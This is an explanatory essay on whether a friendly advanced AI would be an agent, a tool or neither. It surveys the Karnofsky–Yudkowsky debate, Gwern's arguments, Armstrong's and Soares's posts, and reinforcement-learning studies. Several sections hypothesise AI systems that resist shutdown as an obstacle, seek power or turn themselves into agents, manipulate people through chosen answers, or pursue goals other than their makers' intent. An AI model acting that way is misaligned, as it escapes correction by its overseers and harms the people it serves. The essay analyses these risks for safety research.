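# Will friendly advanced AI be an agent, a tool, or neither?

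## What the question asks

Since about 2011, people who write about advanced artificial intelligence have argued over which form to expect it to take and which to hope for. An agent would choose and carry out actions to bring about some outcome, while a tool would work out information or options, show them to people, and let them act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) for neglecting this distinction. He claimed that a tool should be the default picture of AGI, an AI with general ability at a human level or above. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that such a tool would not be trivial to build and was not obviously the way AGI should or would develop. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* follows the debate from this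 exchange to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and more successful commercially.

One short answer from the discussion around Gwern's essay is that a friendly advanced AI, if one exists, is more likely to be an agent than a tool. But the same answer gives much of the probability to "neither", to "both", and to the possibility that the question has no precise mathematical meaning. It gives no numbers, so an agent could be more likely than a tool and still have a probability below 50%.

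The reasoning behind the answer is that mathematicians can define an ideal agent exactly. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an agent that learns about any computable environment and acts to collect the most reward. With that definition, people can start to work out how such a system would go wrong. Nobody has an equivalent definition for tools, so the case for tools relies on analogies with present-day software. That is a reason to doubt confident claims about tools, but less clearly a reason to expect friendly agents. Using a definition to list an agent's failures may help people prevent them, or it may show that there are too many to prevent.

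### The terms

In this report, an advanced AI is friendly if running it makes people better off. Yudkowsky, who brought the term "friendly AI" into use around 2001, meant an AI with benevolent goals. Karnofsky, in a passage that Gwern quotes, held that a tool is neither friendly nor unfriendly, since it has no motivations. If only a system with goals could be friendly, tools would be excluded by definition and there would be little left to ask. Judging systems by their effects leaves open whether a friendly AI will be an agent, a tool, or neither.

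"Aligned" has a narrower meaning. An aligned system does what its developers and users intend, even if what they intend is terrible. Software that tracks down a dictator's critics for him is aligned but not friendly. The same is true of a tool that never misleads anyone, since its owner can still use it to do harm.

A superintelligence outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can't draft a contract or diagnose an illness.

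Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore. A self-driving car, which is an agent, may do much the same calculation and then drive the route. The two systems could share most of their machinery and differ only in that last step, so a tool can be as sophisticated as an agent.

An oracle only answers questions, as a pocket calculator does. This definition covers only the system's output, so an oracle may or may not have goals of its own. For example, a consultant whose bonus depends on the share of her answers that prove correct has a motive to steer her clients towards easy questions, even though all she does is answer them. Gwern, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists this among the problems with oracle AI, along with a stranger one: a system that gains from accurate answers also gains from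 a simpler world, and might use its answers to make the world simpler.

A hybrid design combines parts that have no goals with parts that act. In an airliner, for example, a navigation computer works out the course and an autopilot moves the controls to follow it. The term also covers an agent trained to behave like a tool, much as an assistant with full authority to sign letters might still bring each one to her employer to sign.

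That last case is hard to classify as either an agent or a tool. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, retraining or shutdown by the people in charge without resisting. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* proposes that a thing is corrigible exactly to the extent that people can usefully think of it as a tool, and gives the screwdriver as a central example. If this is right, a fully corrigible agent is also a tool, and anyone splitting the probability between agents and tools must first decide which category to count it under.

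### Bostrom's four types

Much of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts strong AIs into four types. *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading guide to the book, calls these types "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range aims in the world. A tool is software without goals of its own that does what its instructions specify, as ordinary programs do.

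Genies and sovereigns are agents, but oracles are harder to classify. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a subtype of genies, which makes an oracle an agent whose one task is answering questions. Someone who pictures an oracle as a very good search engine would call it a tool instead. Bostrom's tools may not be clearly separate from agents either. The next instalment of the guide, *Superintelligence 16*, reads him as arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, in which case a powerful tool would resemble an agent in the respects that worry people.

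Two forecasters could therefore agree about every detail of a future system and still give different probabilities that it is an agent. Some of the apparent disagreement about the future is really about how to classify oracles.

### Four quantities under one name

"Will friendly AI be an agent?" can sound like a question about what engineers will build, what is safe, or what anyone ought to do. An example from outside AI may help to separate these. Suppose that most people in a town drive to work, a few take the train, and the train is safer. Someone could ask how likely a commuter is to drive, or how likely a driver is to arrive unhurt. They could also pick a commuter who has arrived unhurt and ask how likely it is that this person drove. The answer is "very likely", because nearly everybody drives, so it is not a reason to prefer cars. Finally, the town council might ask how many injuries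 the town would avoid if people switched to the train.

For AI, the counterpart of the first question is how likely people are to build an agent, written P(agent). This probability depends on engineering, money and law, and not directly on whether the agent is good for people.

P(friendly | agent) (the bar means "given") is the chance that an agent turns out friendly if people build one. Most safety arguments are about this probability. Judging which design is safer also requires the same probability for tools and for systems that are neither.

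P(agent | friendly) is the reverse conditional probability, the chance that an AI is an agent given that it is friendly. The short answer above gives this probability. It depends on how often people build each design and how often each design turns out friendly. Agents might make up most friendly AIs because they are the safer design, or because companies build almost nothing else and a few of the attempts succeed. Someone who believes the second explanation should give agents a high probability and still be alarmed by them.

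The effect of choosing a design is a different quantity from the design's safety record, and choosing a design with a good record may improve the outcome only a little. One reason is that the record may reflect the builders. If cautious laboratories prefer tools, the tools may turn out well because of the caution, and a reckless laboratory that switched to tools would gain less than the record suggests. A design may also be safe but not very useful. Arbital gives the example of an oracle that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. People might manage to build it safely, but its proponents can't see how to save the world with it. Finally, other builders may not follow. If one laboratory builds only tools while its rivals build agents, those agents will still affect the outcome.

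A good deal of the debate consists of people answering a claim about one of these quantities with a claim about another. Gwern's commercial argument bears on P(agent): users want things done, so firms will supply systems that do them. Karnofsky made several claims at once. That a tool is the natural default is a claim about what people will build. That a tool would be far safer than an agent concerns the chance of a good result from each design. His further suggestion, that a tool could help researchers work out how to make AI friendly in the first place, is about what people would gain by choosing it. Gwern could be entirely right that the market will favour agents without touching Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer, and the combination of the two would be bad news. (Gwern does dispute the safety claim as well, on separate grounds, such as people's habit of approving a machine's advice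 without checking it.)

### Which system counts

These probabilities are undefined until someone specifies which AI they refer to. That could be the first superintelligence, the most capable one, or all of them taken together, and the choice can reverse the answer.

In *Eigil Rischel's Shortform*, Rischel expects powerful tools or AI services to arrive first and to be mostly safe in a way that agents are not. Gwern's argument is about the most capable systems. Gwern reasons that an agent can do whatever a tool does, since it can always refrain from acting, so the best agent should at least match the best tool. Rischel doubts that this argument predicts how real systems will behave, but both forecasts could be right if the first superintelligence is a tool and the most capable one, some years later, is an agent.

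Which of the two systems deserves attention depends on how events unfold. If the first superintelligence gives its operators a lead that nobody can close, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, then its design matters a great deal and its operators set the terms for later systems. If capability spreads gradually among many firms and countries, being first may matter little.

Friendly advanced AI may also not be a single system. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) a future in which people get superhuman performance from a large collection of specialised services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) compares these services to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, whereas people built the car, the crane and the gun separately and did better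 at all three. The review adds that a service that could run a presidential campaign would not help design a rocket, and that Google Translate and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, were different AIs. The last example was fair evidence for specialisation in 2019, but it is weaker now that one language model translates, writes programs and answers legal questions. The possibility of a collection still matters for the definitions, because the collection could outperform humans at nearly everything even if no single service in it did.

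Anyone who says that "most" friendly AI will be of one kind should explain how they are measuring it. Counting programs would overwhelmingly favour tools, because spreadsheets and map applications are everywhere. Measuring influence might instead favour a handful of agents that trade securities or run power grids.

AI systems that are each good for their users can also add up to something bad. Gwern gives the example of navigation apps, which can make an area's traffic worse when many drivers follow routes that are good for each of them individually. One mechanism is Braess's paradox, in which opening an additional route slows everyone down because each driver picks the quickest route for himself. A world with a million friendly tools and one unfriendly agent may also be a terrible place to live, even though its systems are friendly on average.

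### The possible answers

People who expect advanced AI to go well give four answers about what it would be. Some say it would be an agent, which acts on the world towards goals that its makers got right. Others say it would be a tool, which informs people and leaves every action to them. A third group expects a mixture, in which either parts without goals do much of the thinking while other parts act, or an agent behaves like a tool because its makers built it that way. A fourth group says there is no definite answer, either because the system would fit neither word or because nobody has yet defined "agent" and "tool" precisely enough to give a meaningful probability.

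## The case that it will be an agent

Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents. The first is commercial, since people want things done and a system that has to wait for permission is slow. The second is that agents will be better at working things out, because learning and reasoning involve many choices, and a system that learns to make those choices well will end up knowing more. If only the commercial reason holds, a cautious laboratory that sticks to tools gives up speed and revenue. If both hold, its tools will also give worse answers, so even people who only want advice will have a reason to prefer an agent.

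### The person who approves each step

Gwern argues that users want results more than advice. Drivers want to reach their destination, preferably without driving, and good directions are only a means to that. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds. On this view, firms will replace a tool with an agent as soon as the agent is good enough. Regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters, such as somebody hacking a whole fleet of drones, may delay the change, but Gwern expects the pressure to switch to persist.

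Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much keeping a person in charge limits the speed gained from faster AI. If one part of a process takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose an AI needs a minute to work out a decision and a person needs another minute to approve it, so p is one half. Making the AI ten times faster cuts the total from 120 seconds to 66, which is 1.8 times as fast. Making it a hundred times faster makes the whole process 1.98 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed, because the person still takes a minute.

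The gain from removing the person, however, grows as the AI gets faster. Removing the person halves the total time with the original AI, but cuts it to about a hundredth, from 60.6 seconds to 0.6, with the AI that is a hundred times faster.

Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounted for half of the delay, speeding up the program could at most double the firm's speed, and rivals without an overseer would beat it to the trades. Gwern is therefore not very surprised that Knight Capital, an American firm, lost more than $400 million in 2012 before its staff could stop a faulty trading program. A firm in that business can't stay profitable with many people overseeing its trades, so there may be nobody who can step in quickly.

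People can also make the decisions worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the human players, some well below grandmaster strength, left most of the play to the programs and helped by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes, including mouse slips, decided more and more games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game.

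YouTube had a system that predicted which video a user would watch next, and replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Gwern quotes the researcher who led the work, who called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". That gives a company a good reason to want an agent, though users may not benefit from being led.

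Trading and chess suit the argument unusually well because both have a clear score and in both the person causes a large part of the delay. In a drug trial that lasts six years, a doctor who takes a week to approve the candidate adds only about 0.3% to the time, so removing that step would save almost no time. Amdahl's law also applies only to steps that hold up the next one. A supervisor who sets a spending limit in advance, or audits a sample of decisions afterwards, doesn't slow each decision down. Trading programs, for example, act alone but within tight limits on what they may do.

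The commercial argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that advanced AI will be a tool in the strict sense, where every action waits for a person, but a weaker reason to expect agents with wide powers. RAND has modelled the economics of a "Tool World" and an "Agent World". It calls both boundary scenarios, and much real business will probably fall between them.

### Choosing what to learn

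The second argument relies on Gwern's broad definition of "action", under which a system acts whenever it chooses among options and can learn from the result, even if all the options are inside the computer. Gwern identifies such choices at five levels.

The first is within a single calculation. A neural network that always does the same amount of work wastes effort on easy photographs and skimps on hard ones. One that learns when to stop can spend the effort where it helps. (Its designers have to charge it for each extra step, or it will keep going for as long as it can.)

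The second is training, where a system can choose which examples to learn from next. A network that already recognises ordinary dogs gains little from another picture of an ordinary dog and more from the picture it just got wrong.

The third is collecting data. If a network's collection has 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it should collect more photographs of cats. Choosing data this way can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose that a chemical becomes toxic above some unknown dose between 0 and 1, and that each test shows whether one dose is toxic. Finding the threshold to within a thousandth takes something like a thousand tests if the doses are random. A system that chooses its own doses needs only ten, because it can test the midpoint of the range, discard half and repeat.

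The fourth is the design of the network. A program can choose the number of layers, train the network, test it and choose again.

The fifth is acting on an environment outside the system. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games and reached about professional level. It then played against itself and became superhuman, partly because it explored positions that never appeared in the records. Gwern adds that programs trained only on human games can respond badly to a "ladder", a chase across the board that good players don't play out when it is hopeless. Since experts avoid the worst mistakes, their games contain no examples of how to respond to them. A tool that learned from such records might be dangerous outside routine use even if it had no goals.

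AlphaGo's self-play clearly involves acting towards an outcome, but a network that decides how long to process a photograph is still a tool, because it returns a label and the user decides what to do about it. A map program could also learn when to stop searching for routes without developing any preference about where the driver goes. Much of the argument therefore shows only that good tools will contain a lot of learned decision-making, not that the best systems will be agents.

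Gwern would resist that distinction, arguing that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings. In the essay's example, Google Maps, the owner presumably keeps running experiments on users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and drivers' responses feed back into the service. Gwern suggests that the whole arrangement has become a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. The argument has some merit, but it would also make a breakfast cereal an agent if its maker kept adjusting the recipe to raise sales. If "agent" covers everything that people improve by trial and error, advanced AI will certainly be an agent, but we will learn much less from that prediction about what the AI will be like.

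### What the superset proof shows

Gwern's point that an agent can always refrain from acting also serves as a short proof, because it places the set of possible tools inside the set of possible agents. Let V(x) be how well system x does a given job. The best member of a set can't be worse than the best member of a smaller set inside it, so

max V(x) over agents ≥ max V(x) over tools.

Gwern adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to benefit from its experiments. The inequality also allows a tie, so someone could accept the proof and still believe the best tool is just as intelligent as the best agent.

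A car without a speed limiter can do everything that a car with one can, so its best possible lap time is at least as good. But it isn't necessarily cheaper to run or less likely to crash. The proof about agents is limited in the same way, because it compares the best conceivable systems, not the ones people will manage to build.

Cost is one reason the two comparisons can differ. Gwern admits that agents are harder to implement and may need much more computing power to train. A laboratory that spends half of a fixed budget on teaching a system to act has only half left for making it a good predictor. The ideal agent could still imitate the ideal tool, but the agent this laboratory can afford may be worse than the tool it could have built for the same money. Gwern expects the advantage of agents to grow as computers and datasets get bigger and tasks get harder. This forecast may be right,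 but the proof doesn't support it.

The proof also doesn't cover safety. V measures only success at the job, so a system that scores high while doing serious damage elsewhere still counts as good. More freedom to act raises the best possible result, but it can also make the worst possible result worse.

### Goals behind answers

Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even a system that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think". It has to plan what to find out, pick from an enormous number of possible answers and perhaps improve its own code. He suggests that people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, but she wanted to answer, and she relied on a watch she had chosen and bought and on a brain that evolution had shaped. Strong optimisation has to come from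 somewhere, and Yudkowsky thinks it is frightening to be near unless it shares human values.

In his 2012 critique, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky called this passage vague and said it didn't address the tool he had in mind. Ordinary software already optimises powerfully while leaving the decisions to people. His objection seems right about systems like route planners, which search hard within a problem that a programmer has fixed. The optimisation can also take place in training. Developers may put enormous effort into adjusting a network until it predicts well, and the finished network may have no preference about the effects of its predictions.

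The worry is more convincing for a system that plans its own search. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom imagines software that looks for the best way to find a solution and finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt. *Tools want to become agents* describes a milder way that a tool could become an agent. A tool asked for the best plan should make good use of its owner's resources, and the AI is one of the most useful of these, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out. This could happen even if the tool is honest and has no hidden motive, as long as the owner takes its advice.

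Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res (2023), made a related argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Language models did not behave as though they wanted much, and some people were asking when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two facts were more or less the same. Unforeseen obstacles come up in long projects. A system that turns to something new at each obstacle will fail, so one that succeeds must keep returning to its target.

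Soares uses wanting "in the behaviorist sense" to mean only that persistence, and he makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might reasonably begin to talk as if one did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares calls the point almost tautological, and I-want-it behaviour so defined does come close to being another name for success at long tasks.

 

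The kind of wanting is what matters. A good contractor keeps working toward the client's target through every setback, but stops when the client cancels the job. An AI that did the same would fit the definition and also be corrigible. Alternatively, a language model could revise the plan each month while a person carried it out, and much of the persistence would then come from the person.

Soares's second claim is more worrying, though he gives less argument for it. He says that a system trained to reach one target may end up pursuing another. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they came to want other things, such as good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control.

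### What reinforcement learning has added

Language models provide a partial test of the intelligence argument because developers usually train them in stages. A base model first learns to predict text from a fixed collection, which is close to Gwern's picture of a tool learning from static data. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. If learning by acting is as valuable as Gwern claims, this later stage should produce abilities that the base model lacked.

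Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. This helps separate what a model can do from how reliably it does it. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts.

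Reinforcement learning improved models' performance on single attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models, which had not had this training, caught up and then overtook the trained ones. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9% at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the working on the hardest problems that the models could solve. In one set of school problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest, with at least one sound derivation for 24 of them.

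On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do. That is still useful, because a user who can't check the answers has no way to pick the right one out of 128. But AlphaGo gained more than this from self-play.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found much the same in small models. They gave a model from before reinforcement learning 64 attempts at each of 29 school problems that it had first got wrong and that the trained version got right. It solved all 29. In a related model, much of the early improvement came from presenting answers in the format that the grader required. But over 2,000 further training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

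Other researchers have reported larger gains, and the choice of problems may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained tiny models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. (This is a different Yue.) Pre-training covered arithmetic puzzles of two to ten steps. On puzzles of that length, reinforcement learning improved the model's success on a single attempt but not its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Training on puzzles of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised that chance by as much as 42%. The gains vanished when the training puzzles were too far beyond the model's reach. Reinforcement learning could therefore add new abilities, but only by building on what the model had already learned from prediction.

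The experiments closest to Gwern's argument let the model act several times and see the results. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to use a search tool. Some questions required one search to build on another, such as finding the director of a film and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. Only the trained model solved five of the questions, and only the base model solved one. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because if the two models were equally capable, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

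In their other, more telling comparison, Zhai and colleagues trained a third copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems. It solved only 73 of the test questions. The model that learned by trying solved nine questions that the imitator missed, while the imitator solved one that the other model missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The result supports the claim that a system learns something from its own attempts that it doesn't learn from imitating an expert. However, the expert solutions were constructed from annotations in the dataset, and better demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

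Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained models kept their lead over base models as the number of attempts grew, if each attempt allowed enough turns. Yet the trained models' individual steps were generally no better. When both models faced the same situation in a programming task, the trained model chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time, but just after an error it did so 67.3% of the time. Starting from the same errors, the trained model finished 38.5% of the tasks and the base model 22.9%.

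This is a small-scale version of what Soares described. Training on tasks with many turns made the model better at recovering from setbacks, even though its ordinary moves had not improved. But recovering from a bug is far from resisting shutdown, and the experiment doesn't show that the model would pursue anything outside the task.

These results favour a modest version of the intelligence argument, in which prediction supplies most of the ability, and practice makes it reliable and adds something on tasks with many steps. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached". None of these experiments used the largest models, and much longer training on those might add more.

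The training method also doesn't determine whether the resulting system is an agent or a tool. A model that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning and now only prints solutions is a tool. A pure predictor becomes part of an agent if someone writes a program that calls it repeatedly and carries out its suggestions. Even if reinforcement learning does make models cleverer, people could still use the cleverer models as tools.

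### From successful agents to friendly ones

Suppose that advanced AI is an agent in 900 of 1,000 possible futures and a tool in the other 100. If one agent in a hundred is friendly and half of the tools are, there are 9 friendly agents and 50 friendly tools, so only 15% of the friendly systems are agents. If one agent in five is friendly instead, there are 180 friendly agents, and the share rises to 78%. The argument from markets and intelligence supports the claim that advanced AI will probably be an agent. Showing that friendly advanced AI will probably be one too requires a separate argument that people can align agents, or at least that they would do about as badly with tools.

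Yudkowsky and Bostrom both give reasons to think that tools would be little easier to make friendly than agents. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky allows that an oracle is possible but says it is a large problem in friendly AI to make one that answers questions as its programmers meant them and has no other effects on the world. An oracle that could correctly program an AI to always do the right thing would already need to understand what the right thing is. Bostrom, in pages that Gwern quotes, argues that if a powerful tool is likely to develop agent-like behaviour by accident, it would be better to build an agent on purpose, so that programmers can see which criteria determine what it does. If they are right, tools have only a small safety advantage, and agents should make up about the same share of friendly systems as of all systems.

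Competition to build agents isn't a reason to expect them to be friendly. Karnofsky pointed out that a programmer who releases an agent to win a race is unlikely to slow down for a theory of friendliness. Soares thinks that a capable agent will probably pursue something other than what its makers intended, and that it would treat their attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

A critical review beneath Soares's post lists three ways to avoid the problem. An agent might want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Its developers might shape its wants so that turning on people never appeals to it, even in unfamiliar situations; the reviewer considers this sound in principle but doubts that it is practical. Or people could decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. This third option might well be safer, but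 it gives up the prediction that agents will win, so anyone who expects friendly AI to be an agent of this kind is relying on one of the first two.

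## The case that it could be a tool

In 2012, Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute assumed AI would be an agent without arguing for it. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he points to a 2008 paper in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defines an AI of any design as having goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Anyone who accepts that definition rules out tools before looking at the evidence. Karnofsky preferred to start from the software that people were already using.

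### One calculation with two endings

Google Maps looks for a good route, but it isn't designed to get the driver to take it, so nothing in its design favors tricking anyone. Karnofsky granted that someone could invent a utility function to fit what the program does, as they could for any set of actions, but no such function drives it. Watson, IBM's question-answering program, played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could also run as a tool that just lists its best answers with a score for each.

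Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions with the same beginning. Both systems calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then carries out A. The tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions would give a high P. Programmers can choose either ending if they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky said is possible in nearly all modern software. He also suggested, without much confidence, that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions before carrying one out.

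The tool has no instruction to make P large in the world, so Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that the tool wants anything. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first, but this would be an error rather than an attempt to deceive. He thought this also distinguished his tool from the oracles he had read about, which were either hostile agents locked in a box or agents carefully designed to want to answer helpfully.

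For this reason, he pictured general AI as a tool by default. Software kept overtaking people in new fields and could still run as a tool, so he expected that general AI probably could too. Such a tool would also be very useful, letting people inspect its reasoning and safely test a utility function before giving it to an agent. It might even help so much with the problem of friendliness that all earlier work on the subject would become irrelevant.

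### The program in the emails

Karnofsky had already written the idea as a short program, which he emailed in May 2011 to Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published it with the rest of their correspondence in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

Suppose a town asks the program how to reduce flood damage. The program's first line reads the request and turns it into a utility function, here a rule that gives higher scores to outcomes with less damage. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand what the town wanted about as well as a person would.

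The next line loops through a fixed list of all possible actions, such as building a wall or widening the river. For each action, `prediction_function` predicts the outcome from a fixed data set too large for any person to process. The following line scores that outcome with the utility function. If the score beats the best so far, the program saves the action and its score in place of the old ones.

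When the loop ends, `report` displays the winning action. It breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and assumptions, much as Google Maps shows a route.

If f is the prediction function and U the utility function, the program finds the action a that maximises

U(f(a, D))

and shows it to the town. An agent could run exactly the same loop and then build the wall.

Karnofsky thought only `prediction_function` had to do anything that people and computers couldn't already do. He imagined it using the human method of prediction on better hardware with more data. He thought computers could overtake people at prediction as they had at arithmetic, practically overnight and without rewriting their own code. Tallinn replied that `prediction_function` was the part that worried him, and later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems underneath.

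### Four missing parts

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) counted four "magical" components in the program, meaning only that nobody had explained how they would work. The program has to understand what the user wants, model the world, find a plan and explain it to the user.

Finding a plan is harder than the loop makes it seem, because no program can check every possible action. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^20 plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Even route planners take shortcuts. Yudkowsky gives the example of search methods that can guarantee a route within a known factor of the best one, but not the best one itself. The plan therefore depends on the shortcuts as well as the utility function, so the town could specify its goal perfectly and still not know what sort of plan to expect.

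Yudkowsky also doubted that a faster copy of human prediction would be enough. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, which no human brain can do unaided. They succeeded by inventing a new method and running it on computers. A tool that outdid humanity at such problems would therefore have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much more than a better Google Maps would do.

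In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky applied his idea to AIXI, which has an exact mathematical definition. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, then carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the process only once it had reliably produced good policies.

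Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can aim only at patterns in its own input, such as a reward signal, and that nobody knew how to make it aim at something in the outside world. Its internal model could also take any form, so it might contain nothing that a person would recognise as a river or a town. Karnofsky replied that developers of ordinary software had repeatedly overcome problems like these. For example, he wouldn't understand a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but he can follow the route it displays on a map.

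They disagreed about how often this works. Yudkowsky gave the example of the program that won a million-dollar contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of finding out. The reason hardly matters for a film, because the viewer can watch it and judge, but it matters more for a flood wall, which a town can't try out before building it.

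### Answers chosen for their effect

Explaining the plan may be the hardest part. If a user asks a chess program why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a protein as a cancer cure, people may be unable to confirm even that the molecule will fold as the tool predicts. They could test the protein in a laboratory, which is a good reason not to insist on understanding everything. But testing works only for plans that people can first try on a small scale.

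The natural remedy, having the tool choose explanations that people can follow, carries a danger that Yudkowsky illustrates with an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program answers that there is no cure and that he will certainly die soon, and it gives the answer's reliability as 99.999%. In despair he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and fulfils the prediction.

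The program only gave an answer, but it chose that answer by predicting how the patient would react, so the answer worked as an action that the patient carried out. Scoring the program on something else may not help. If it is scored only on how well things turn out, it may give a false answer because that leads to a result that it counts as good. If it is scored on how happy the patient is, it may talk him into taking drugs.

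Karnofsky could fairly object that his program doesn't work like this. The loop scores treatments, and `report` displays the winner by a fixed method that ignores how anyone will respond. A commenter on his critique pointed out that `prediction_function` could estimate either what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program recommends it. Only the second version rewards the program for influencing its reader. A designer could insist on the first, but the program would then recommend some excellent plans that nobody would agree to follow.

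A fixed display has problems too, because every plan has countless effects and somebody must decide which ones to show. Yudkowsky imagines a plan that rescues someone's grandmother from a burning house but destroys her music collection. The program will display this effect only if it has information that music matters to people, and if it lists every effect instead, the list will be too long for anyone to read.

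Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concluded in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that the ability to summarise plans is nearly the whole problem. An AI asked to prevent human suffering might find that the most efficient plan is to kill everyone. Karnofsky hoped that people would see this on the AI's list of options and choose something else. But the plan would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician and typing a series of commands, and readers would have to rely on the summary to learn that these steps would kill everyone.

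A summary can leave out the worst consequence without any intention to deceive. If the town's flood wall would send the water into the next town, and `report` covers only damage within the town that asked, the display will be accurate but won't show that the neighbours would drown. A careful official would ask what happens downstream, but only because people already know that flood walls do this. People also can't design a good summary by comparing several, because they don't know what each one omits. Armstrong suggests training the system on small problems where people do know, but he points out that this doesn't guarantee good summaries of plans that would change the whole future.

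### Harmful plans that nobody asked for

Armstrong found one advantage in a tool. Suppose a plan begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start on it, but people following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. A tool that predicts this won't recommend the plan, because the plan wouldn't work. But such a tool would also favour plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a tool would be slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

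His other objection, mentioned earlier, is that a tool's best plan may be to become an agent. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that the plan doesn't have to say so openly. It could be a complicated plan that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or it could copy the tool's software into an agent. It could also arrange for people to keep consulting the tool and always do what it says, so that the tool acts through them.

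One commenter replied that people could ask a tool to make a million paperclips and stop. Creating an agent that kept making paperclips would violate that request. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Both points seem right, and which one matters depends on the actions the tool can recommend. Karnofsky's program considers every possible action, so it might recommend giving it more power, while a route planner that can recommend only roads never will. People can therefore make a tool safer by restricting what it can recommend, but they will give up some of the usefulness that made a general tool attractive.

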